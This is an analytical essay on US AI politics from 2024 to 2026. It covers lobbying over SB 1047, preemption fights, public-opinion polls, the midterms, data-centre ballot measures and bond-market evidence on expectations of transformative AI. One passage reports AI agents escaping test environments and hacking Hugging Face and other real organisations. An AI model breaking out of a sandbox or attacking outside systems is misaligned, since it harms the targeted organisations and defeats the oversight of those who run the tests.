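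Opponents of SB 1047 also lobbied Newsom heavily. The American Prospect reported that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a lobbyist with close ties to Newsom, and that the startup investor Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in California. Eight California Democrats in Congress asked for a veto. Three of them, whose districts include parts of Silicon Valley, had received about $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software firms that belonged to industry groups that opposed the bill. That figure includes donations from employees. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, which draws on anonymous supporters of the bill, instead emphasises Newsom's donors, such as the investor Ron Conway.

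These connections make it plausible that lobbying influenced the veto, but they don't prove it. Newsom had signed more than a dozen other bills on AI risks in the previous 30 days, so he did not always do what the industry wanted.

The polls suggest that Newsom risked little by ignoring them. In July, 59% supported the bill, but only 52% wanted him to sign it and 47% wanted their own legislators to vote for it. If their state representative supported the bill, 38% said they would be more likely to vote for that representative and 16% less likely, while 47% said it would make no difference. People also tend to overstate how much a single issue will affect their vote when a pollster has just asked them a dozen questions about it.

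### Congress and the ten-year moratorium

In 2025 the argument moved to federal preemption, in which a national rule blocks state laws on the same subject. The House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision.

This time the leading companies lost. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes the moratorium as a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, and White House advisers supported it. But Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. Republican senators had listened to state officials in their own party who wanted to keep their powers.

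Senators were less united than the 99–1 vote suggests. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had reached a deal with Ted Cruz to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. After the deal collapsed, the moratorium had little chance of surviving, and even Cruz, its main advocate, voted to remove it.

Opponents of the moratorium claimed that the public was on their side. In Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025), Alexandra Reeve Givens, the head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, says the vote reflected how unpopular the moratorium was among voters and state leaders. Public hostility may well have made the vote easier, but the reasons senators gave were about present harms and did not depend on human-level AI. Maria Cantwell, who led the effort with Blackburn, spoke of robocalls, deepfakes and autonomous vehicles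 in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) attributes similar concerns to the Republican dissenters, along with concerns about jobs and states' rights.

### From executive orders to a federal floor

The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress, in steps described in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order of 11 December 2025 directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge them in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission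 sought comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws.

In Utah, informal pressure from the White House may have been enough to stop a state AI bill. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed". In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't keep him from winning, but the result doesn't show that voters chose him because of the bill.

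Congress returned to the subject in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A week later the AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters (*The AI Safety Majority*, 2026). Of these, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a federal law, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, 16% would bar states from regulating it, and 14% were not sure.

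The institute adds the first two groups together and says that 70% want states to keep some authority. An industry lobbyist could just as accurately add the first and third and say that 66% would accept federal rules that eventually replace state ones. The result is strong evidence that voters oppose banning state laws while Congress does nothing, as the 2025 moratorium would have done, but it doesn't show what they think of a federal law that sets its own standards and overrides state laws.

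This also helps reconcile two polls from the SB 1047 dispute. In the Chamber's poll, 51% thought the federal government was best placed to make AI safety policy and 25% preferred the states. In the joint poll, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress didn't act, and 34% wanted only federal regulation. Many voters seem to prefer a national law but would rather have a state law than none.

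In the 2026 poll, support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When asked about a local data centre, 57% chose to ban it if the alternative was a centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did if the alternative included safety rules and protections for workers. Respondents preferred mandatory safety standards for advanced AI to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to a temporary ban on more powerful systems by 66% to 21%. They also preferred the temporary ban to no regulation, by 63% to 17%. A campaigner could truthfully quote that last result to show that voters want a ban, though most of them preferred standards when they had that option.

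The institute does not always present its results carefully. One heading claims that more than 65% of Republicans supported every oversight measure it tested, but the report gives 61% for government-led safety standards. Opponents of preemption on the right also publish polls. The Institute for Family Studies says in *The Artificial Politics of AI* (2026) that it worded its questions as neutrally as possible, and that several respondents still accused it of bias in favour of the AI industry. Those complaints show that some respondents strongly disliked AI, but they don't establish that the wording was neutral.

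By December 2026 no federal statute had overridden state AI laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would stop states from adding obligations for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November, Trahan published a revised outline that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stricter state laws would remain in force. She had not released the full text (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Democrats won Congress in the midterms and take over in January, but the Cato Institute expects federal debate to stall and more states to act.

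### The state laws that passed

Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's successor to SB 1047, exactly a year after the veto. It requires large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The law's opening findings rely on recommendations from an expert group that Newsom convened after the veto. They cite no poll and no expected date for human-level AI, and they mention the public's views only to say that transparency would increase public trust.

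SB 53 also leaves out the earlier requirement for an emergency shutdown capability, which 73% of Californians supported and only 6% opposed in July 2024. The omission suggests that legislators were not following the polls closely.

Californians did support much of what remained. Carnegie Endowment (2025) surveyed 1,601 adults in the state that June and July, and found support for making companies test their most advanced systems and provide detailed plans for preventing harm, with only a small partisan divide. But Carnegie published the results in October, after Newsom signed the law, so the published survey can't have persuaded him to sign it.

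Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and California passed SB 813 and AB 1405 in September. Majorities had told pollsters since 2023 that they wanted AI regulation, including when bills failed, so the passage of these laws doesn't show that polls influenced legislators. Better evidence would be a sponsor changing a bill after seeing a poll, or a legislator at a hearing citing voters' expectations as a reason to support a bill.

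### Public support, lobbying and expert advice

Public opinion doesn't easily explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but signed SB 53 in 2025, since Californians supported strong safety rules in both years. SB 53 was less demanding, followed a report by experts Newsom had chosen, and had Anthropic's endorsement. Each of these made it easier for him to sign, and there is no good way to separate their effects.

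Industry influence also has limits. Companies failed to save the federal moratorium, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite a trade group's request for a veto. But Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, while the AI company xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original. By the same trade group's count, legislatures enacted 131 of the 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%. So even when public support is broad, the outcome depends a great deal on lobbying, legal threats and the details of each bill.

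The forecasts of human-level AI that entered the debate came from the people building it. During the fight over SB 1047, The American Prospect pointed out that leading companies thought it could arrive within five years. A senior safety researcher at one of them argued that voluntary safety commitments work until AI approaches human level, when competition between companies overrides them. If that is right, an early arrival date is a reason to pass binding rules soon, whatever the public expects.

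State legislators have made a simpler argument about speed. In Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Fiefia objects to blocking state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI". His argument depends only on AI continuing to change fast enough to create new risks within that time.

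## Autumn 2026: calls to slow down, a White House accord and the midterms

Majorities of Americans had told pollsters since 2023 that they wanted slower AI development, but federal policy had barely changed. In the second half of 2026, AI systems escaped from tests and attacked real organisations, the heads of leading companies began asking for a slower pace, and the country voted in the midterms. Voters, company leaders and the attacks all put pressure on officials in roughly the same direction, so it takes care to work out which of them influenced officials.

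### From the July attack to the accord

In July OpenAI acknowledged that its AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks without supervision, had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) mentions several similar incidents, in which agents from major firms breached the websites of companies, research institutions and government agencies. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests.

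Employees then called for slower development in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. In early September an Anthropic researcher quit over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within a decade at more than 10%.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. He committed Anthropic to the first of these unilaterally. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also backed a slowdown.

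President Trump dismissed calls for more regulation, saying the United States had to keep its lead over China. But on 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court.

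### Five polls in September

Five organizations ran national polls of Americans between Amodei's essay and the accord. Public First, which also produced the 55% figure for human-level AI, ran the first for Politico, and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports the American results. YouGov ran the second, which CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes mostly without percentages. Ipsos ran the third, which the Reuters report covers. The other two are Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the AP-NORC poll, which the Associated Press covered in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, published by the Los Angeles Times.

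| Poll | Dates in September | US adults | Question about pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 | 2,064 | Pause because AI is "good enough", or continue because of the benefits | 48% pause, 31% continue |
| CBS/YouGov | 16–18 | 2,051 | What should happen to AI development | Most want it slower, very few want it stopped |
| Reuters/Ipsos | 17–20 | 1,277 | Would slowing down be a good or a bad thing | 55% good, 13% bad |
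| Quinnipiac | 24–27 | 1,202 | Four options for what AI companies should do | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 | 2,140 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

Support for slowing down or stopping therefore ranges from 48% to 77%, and much of the range comes from differences in the answer options. Politico's respondents could choose a pause or continued progress, and about a fifth chose neither. People who wanted development to continue more slowly had no obvious option. Quinnipiac included one, and it was the most popular choice. Another 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose "stop", but that option meant stopping only until the systems' safety could be evaluated, so the result doesn't contradict CBS News's finding that very few people wanted to stop AI.

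China had a similar effect. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Yet most respondents to the CBS/YouGov poll thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China. People can hold both views if a poll doesn't make them choose, so Trump and his critics could each cite a different poll in support of their position.

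AP-NORC asked people about the pace of AI, not what anyone should do about it. Pointer writes that 70% of people under 30 "think the technology should be slowed", but that is the share who called its pace too fast. The two opinions probably go together for most people. However, one respondent the Associated Press interviewed, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, expected AI to keep speeding up and said the speed didn't bother her.

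### Worry without a date

Quinnipiac found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% may include people who think such a threat very unlikely, since they only had to be somewhat concerned about something that could potentially happen. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who called this "almost certain". I doubt that everyone in that 17% believes it firmly enough to plan for it.

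Quinnipiac found that 52% of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous agents doing so, even though autonomous agents had featured heavily in the summer's news.

None of the reported findings from the five polls gives a date for human-level AI. Politico asked about AI *eventually* destroying humanity, without a time frame. Public First missed an opportunity to repeat its own question about when human-level AI will arrive, two months after the most alarming AI incident so far.

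The polls give some idea of whether worry rose. In the Reuters/Ipsos series, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. If the August sample was about as large as September's, the margin of error on that change is nearly 4 points, so the rise may be chance. A Quinnipiac University Poll found 53% expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. That question was about daily life, and answers to one about human survival, asked in both months, might have changed more.

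Support for caution was already high before the summer's incidents. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, in which eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. Reuters and Ipsos found similar shares, 73% and 23%, nine months later. In the Fox poll, 63% were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Worry was growing slowly, and neither the attack on Hugging Face nor Amodei's essay seems to have changed opinion abruptly, although 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that companies were calling for a slowdown.

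Distrust may explain why the warnings had little effect. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. About half of Politico's respondents thought those leaders believed their own warnings that AI could kill humanity, but 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

### How much AI mattered to voters

On 3 November Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reports that 56% of voters in NBC's exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. In other polls, AI ranked close to the bottom of voters' concerns.

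The exit poll asked people to rate one issue at a time, so a voter could call every issue on the list a major factor. CBS News (2026) reports that about nine in ten voters called corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. According to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), data centres were a major factor for over half. CBS's reports may not independently confirm NBC's figure, because American television networks have traditionally shared one exit poll.

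Very few voters chose AI when polls asked them to name a single issue. The Cato Institute cites an October poll by the New York Times and Siena in which fewer than 1% named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, quotes the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, whose firm, Cygnal, found after the election that AI came last, at 1%. Two more polls fall in between: Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026) and an AP-NORC poll reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*.

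| Poll | What voters judged | AI or data centres | Living costs or the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBS exit poll | Major factor in the vote | Over 50% | About 90% |
| Pew, published in October | "Very important" to the vote | 44% | 84% |
| AP-NORC, before the election | High priority for the next Congress | About 40%, for new AI laws | About 80% |

These results can all be true of the same electorate. Out of 100 voters, 56 might say AI mattered to them, but 55 of those might still put prices, corruption or democracy first, in which case AI would have decided very few votes.

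AI ranks low partly because these lists set it against long-established issues. It came eleventh of 16 issues in Pew's survey, but the 44% who called it very important was within 2 points of the shares for abortion and gun policy, on which American candidates have campaigned for decades. Democratic voters were much more likely than Republican ones to call AI very important (54% against 34%). But the share who call AI the most important issue, the strictest measure, was no higher in October 2026 than in AI Impacts' 2023 estimate.

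The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it, so the 56% would have included both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of superintelligence.

### Whether data centres won votes for Democrats

In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his opponent, Senator Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him. Voters who opposed data centres in their own community backed Brown, according to CBS News. Nationally, most opponents of data centres also voted Democratic.

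*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (The Conversation, 2026) tested the connection with a representative survey of 1,000 adults in August. Of the respondents who opposed data centres, 48% intended to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Opposition was still associated with an intention to vote Democratic after controlling for partisanship, ideology and demographics.

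That is reasonable evidence of a link, but the causation could run either way. Trump promoted data centres energetically, saying that Americans who didn't want one might prefer "squalor", and people who disliked him may have turned against data centres for that reason. This would fit Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters often choose a politician first and the policies afterwards. Opposition to Trump and concern about other issues are also a simpler explanation for the Democrats' victory. In the AP Voter Poll of about 80,000 voters, reported in Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026), about four in ten said they had voted to express opposition to Trump. Most named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue.

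Money from the AI industry doesn't seem to have helped its candidates much. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that campaign groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories.

### Forty of 41 local measures

Voters in ten states also decided 41 local ballot measures about data centres, and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven, according to Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). Early counts differed slightly. On the morning after the vote, Engadget reported 45 measures, including 20 in Ohio.

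Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77% of voters across all the ballot measures rejected data centre development. In Ohio, Sunbury passed its ban on large facilities with 79% of the vote and Perry passed restrictions with 87%, according to WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026).

These votes were on local measures, and no state banned data centres, although the full title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says all ten states voted to do so. Five Ohio towns, including Urbana and Piqua, approved outright bans. At least five others, including Sunbury and Trenton, banned only centres that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. One measure in Maine imposed a 180-day moratorium, and one in Kansas prohibited a type of battery storage. The industry's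 only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a rule that would have required public hearings before the town approved large industrial projects.

Many projects will also go ahead regardless. Ohio has more than 200 planned or under construction, and WVXU reports that those with permits will largely proceed. State law often protects approvals developers already hold.

A 40-to-1 result doesn't gauge national opinion, because measures appear where opponents have organised, and citizens rather than elected officials proposed more than half of these. But national polls also show opposition. The Conversation's researchers found that 65% of Americans and 52% of Republicans opposed data centres in their communities.

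Their respondents also explained their opposition in their own words. Environmental damage came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15%, and utility costs in 10%. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. Ohio voters gave WVXU similar reasons, mainly electricity bills, but also noise, pollution, water and secretive officials. All of these reasons to oppose a data centre would apply equally if human-level AI were impossible.

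Attitudes to AI do play some part. In the CBS exit poll, people who thought AI would do more harm than good tended to oppose a local data centre, while people who expected it to help society were more open to one. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, told a Newsweek event that voters weren't angry about any one thing AI had done, but felt the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control. This is only one adviser's impression, but expectations of rapid change might enter politics this way, as a general unease not tied to any date.

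### What Congress and the states did next

Congress had too little time between the polls and the midterms to pass anything. On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance of acting before the midterms had essentially gone, though a few senators were still trying. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate than before but saw no quick route to a law. The House was in recess until November.

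When Congress returned, it took up electricity and chips first. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains that the bill would change federal permitting and tell the energy regulator to protect households from the costs of supplying data centres. Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election can't have prompted it, although it may have added votes. The bill still needed amendments and a final vote.

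Members of both parties also wanted to use the annual defence bill to restrict exports of advanced chips to China. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a proposed Senate amendment would ban exports of some of the most powerful chips, and that the House had passed its version of the bill without a comparable measure. Such a ban might slow Chinese AI, but it wouldn't slow American AI, the subject of the September polls.

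Democrats were still arguing about which committee should handle the safety of the models themselves. Senator Chris Van Hollen wanted a joint panel of both chambers, and Senator John Hickenlooper proposed a Senate select committee. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a House select panel to protect their own jurisdiction. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, the main bill on frontier models, introduced it in July and were still revising it.

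| What majorities wanted | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Companies required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development (86%, Quinnipiac) | A voluntary accord with external auditors, and no federal statute |
| Slower development, or a stop until safety can be evaluated (77%, Quinnipiac) | The president refused, and OpenAI cancelled one release on its own decision |
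| Safety ahead of staying in front of other countries (73%, Reuters/Ipsos) | Trump still gave the race with China as a reason against regulation |
| No data centre in their own community (65%, The Conversation) | 40 local measures passed, and most approved projects continued |

States had already passed several AI laws before the election. It left Democrats with 30 governorships, six more than before, and full control of six more state governments. Many of the winners had promised to act on data centres, but most new governors take office in January. At least one new member of Congress, William Lawrence of Michigan, called for a pause in AI development during a campaign built on opposing local data centres.

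### Who moved whom

Public opinion affected data centres. Annenberg found local opposition rising between spring and summer, well before Amodei's essay. Residents drafted ballot measures and voted for them. Such measures bypass legislators, the usual targets of lobbying, which may be why the industry lost so heavily. Data Center Resistance, a group that opposes data centres, claims that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1. As election day approached, Republican candidates who had supported data centres also began to distance themselves from them, presumably because they expected voters to punish them. In Pew's survey, 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, and 8% liked such leaders.

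Public opinion explains the accord much less well. A large majority had supported caution for three years without any similar agreement, whereas the president signed this one within three months of the Hugging Face attack and 17 days after Amodei's essay. Events and company leaders explain that timing better. Two of the five September polls can't have contributed, because Quinnipiac and AP-NORC published their results after the signing, on the next day and on 8 October respectively.

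Trump may still have had the election in mind, since it was five weeks away. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, and a voluntary agreement is an easy way to reassure people. But he was also telling voters that he would not slow development, which he would be unlikely to do if their opinion was guiding him. He also had little to fear from them over AI if only 1% cast their votes because of it.

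It is also unclear whether company leaders changed public opinion. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, from August 2023, quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic on the gap between a cautious public and a less cautious elite. Three years later, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were asking for a slower pace, while the public's answers had barely changed. The leaders had adopted something like the public's view, I think most likely because of what their own systems had done that summer. They seem to have influenced the White House without much changing what ordinary people thought, so the idea that leaders shape both opinion and policy is only half supported here.

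Even company leaders had limited influence. By September they wanted a slowdown so that government regulation could catch up, but the accord contained neither. Federal policy stayed close to what the president wanted, against the stated wishes of the public and several of the companies. He keeps that power in the new Congress. Democrats have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, short of the 60 senators normally needed to end debate on a bill and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto.

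## Do expectations of human-level AI move investment?

Two days after voters backed limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, US shares had their worst day since April 2025. Many reports connected the two events, but shares can fall for many reasons. The people who voted for the limits were also mostly worried about electricity, water and noise, not about when human-level AI will arrive.

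Expectations about AI could affect investment through four groups of people. The general public votes, objects to building projects and decides what to buy. Small investors choose shares or funds for their own savings. Professional investors manage much larger sums for other people, and the companies that build AI decide how many data centres to order. Polls such as Public First's cover only the general public. They also count each person equally, although investors with more money have more effect on prices. Suppose 90 of 100 investors together hold a tenth of all bonds and the other ten hold the rest. If only the 90 expect human-level AI by 2040, a poll of all 100 would show 90% expecting it, even though those investors hold only 10% of the bonds.

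Public expectations of when human-level AI will arrive hardly changed between 2018 and 2025, so they can't explain the growth in spending on AI. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips (capital expenditure). According to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), that was 84% of what they spent on such assets in all of 2024. Companies might spend less if nobody believed in AI's future, but no study appears to have linked investment of any kind to when people tell pollsters they expect human-level AI.

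### The interest-rate argument

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that long-term real interest rates (rates after subtracting inflation) should be high if investors expect AI to transform the economy soon. They define transformative AI as technology that affects humanity at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. It need not match every human ability.

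People who expect to be much richer in 2040 have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. If many of them act on this, lenders become scarce and borrowers have to offer higher rates. A standard formula, the Ramsey rule, expresses the idea:

r = ρ + θ*g*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *g* is the growth rate of consumption that people expect, ρ (rho) measures impatience (the extra return people want simply for waiting), and θ (theta) measures how quickly additional spending loses value to people as they get richer.

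With ρ at 1%, θ at 1 and expected growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 3%. If investors see a 30% chance that AI will raise growth to 20% a year, expected growth becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%, and the real interest rate rises to 8.4%.

Fear of extinction also pushes interest rates up, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. In the formula, a 1% chance of extinction each year adds about one percentage point to ρ. Chow and colleagues regard this as an advantage of their method, since rates should rise whether investors expect AI to make everyone rich or to kill everyone.

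The 8.4% ignores risk, which matters greatly for long-term bonds. Suppose a bond pays one dollar in 30 years. If growth is 20% a year, people will be more than 200 times richer by then, and an extra dollar will matter little to them. The bond's value today therefore comes almost entirely from the 70% chance that growth stays at 2%. With risk included, the same assumptions give a real interest rate of about 7.9% on a one-year bond, 5.9% on a ten-year bond and only 4.2% on a 30-year bond. So even if investors took a 30% chance of explosive growth seriously, the 30-year rate could rise by little more than one percentage point.

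Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada to test whether growth and real interest rates move together. Higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. These bonds have existed for only a few decades, so the 20-year periods overlap heavily and provide very few independent observations, as the researchers acknowledge. They also calculated real rates for 89 countries using professional inflation forecasts and found a similar relationship.

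In the essay that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it. The low rates are consistent with both explanations, and an investor who believes the second may have to wait decades for others to agree.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the argument also treats economic growth as a single thing, when growth can mean either more of what people already buy or things they have never been able to buy. Someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds 30 years of healthy life has a strong reason to save for it, and saving lowers interest rates. The extinction half of the argument has a similar gap, because a person who sees a 20% chance of catastrophe still sees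 an 80% chance of needing retirement savings.

### Bond yields when new models come out

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that US government bond yields fell around the dates when leading laboratories released new models. A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns at the current price, so yields fall when prices rise. An MIT Sloan article on the study, which wrongly says that bond prices fell, gives the early sample as 15 release dates. A revised version from July 2026 covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

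Bond yields fell around the AI model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall seems to have begun before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some of the models. To check that the pattern wasn't luck, the researchers compared it with yield changes around randomly chosen dates in the same years. They also repeated the analysis with up to three releases left out at a time, and allowed for other news such as central bank meetings.

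They then used Metaculus forecasts to divide the releases into good and bad news about the pace of AI progress. A release counted as good news if the users' median date for general AI moved earlier around it, and as bad news if the date moved later. Yields fell mainly around the good-news releases, and only those falls were statistically significant. This is the closest anyone has come to showing that asset prices move with expected arrival dates. But Metaculus users are enthusiasts, not a sample of the public, and both they and bond traders were reacting to the same releases.

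Yields fell, which is a problem for the simple theory that faster AI progress should push them up. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, with θ at 2, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. Both figures describe the same fall in interest rates, since 2 × 0.049 = 0.098. Taken literally, 30 such releases would have cut expected annual growth by almost 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when investors were investing heavily in AI companies.

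Other explanations allow investors to be optimistic about AI while yields fall:

- AI may shift income towards people who own shares, leaving the more cautious households that buy government bonds to expect less.
- The gains may go to wealthy people who save most of what they receive, and their savings have to go somewhere safe.
- Faster growth would bring the government more tax revenue and make its debt safer, so investors would accept a lower return. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, favour this explanation.

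PIMCO's *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates* also expects AI to lower real rates in the medium term, though PIMCO sells bond funds and has an interest in telling clients that bonds will do well. A follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), compares open models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. According to Andrews and Farboodi's summary, yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones. This is hard to explain if only the speed of AI progress matters.

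Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take transformative AI seriously, and the statistical evidence for some reaction is fairly good. What investors believe is much less clear, and the bond data don't show when they expect transformative AI to arrive.

Share prices are even harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues note that rapid growth would raise companies' future profits but also the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall. The prospect of extinction would lower share prices. A high price for Nvidia is therefore compatible with quite different beliefs about human-level AI.

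### What the companies spend, and the reasons they give

The companies that build AI influence investment more directly than anyone else. Fitzgerald collected the spending plans that the four largest gave investors during 2026.

| Planned capex for 2026 ($ billion) | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
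| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

The clearest sign that expected arrival dates influence these plans comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. On an earnings call in October 2025, he told analysts that some people expected superintelligence within a few years, while others thought it would take five years, seven years or longer. He thought Meta should build capacity early so that it would be "prepared for the most optimistic cases" (Meta, 2025). He was talking about superintelligence, not human-level AI, and he did not mention public expectations.

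A company can build computing capacity early without believing that superintelligence is near. Suppose, using invented figures, that building too early would waste $20 billion, while having too few computers when superintelligence arrives would cost $180 billion in lost business. Building early is then worthwhile if the chance of an early arrival is above 10%, the point at which the expected losses are equal (0.1 × $180 billion = 0.9 × $20 billion). Huge spending is therefore poor evidence that a company confidently expects superintelligence soon.

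By July 2026, Zuckerberg was giving more ordinary reasons for investing in AI as well. He told analysts that AI investments were speeding up Meta's existing business (Meta, 2026). In remarks quoted in PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*, he said there was "nowhere near enough compute for all the demand" and that other firms were offering to buy Meta's computing capacity at a premium.

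The October results support the claim about demand. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that revenue at Google's cloud division, which rents out computers, more than doubled in a year to $30.7 billion, and Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39% to $46 billion. A company with customers waiting has a reason to build more data centres even if its managers think human-level AI is impossible. Executives also use these calls to persuade shareholders, so neither the visionary nor the commercial reasons they give reliably show what they privately expect.

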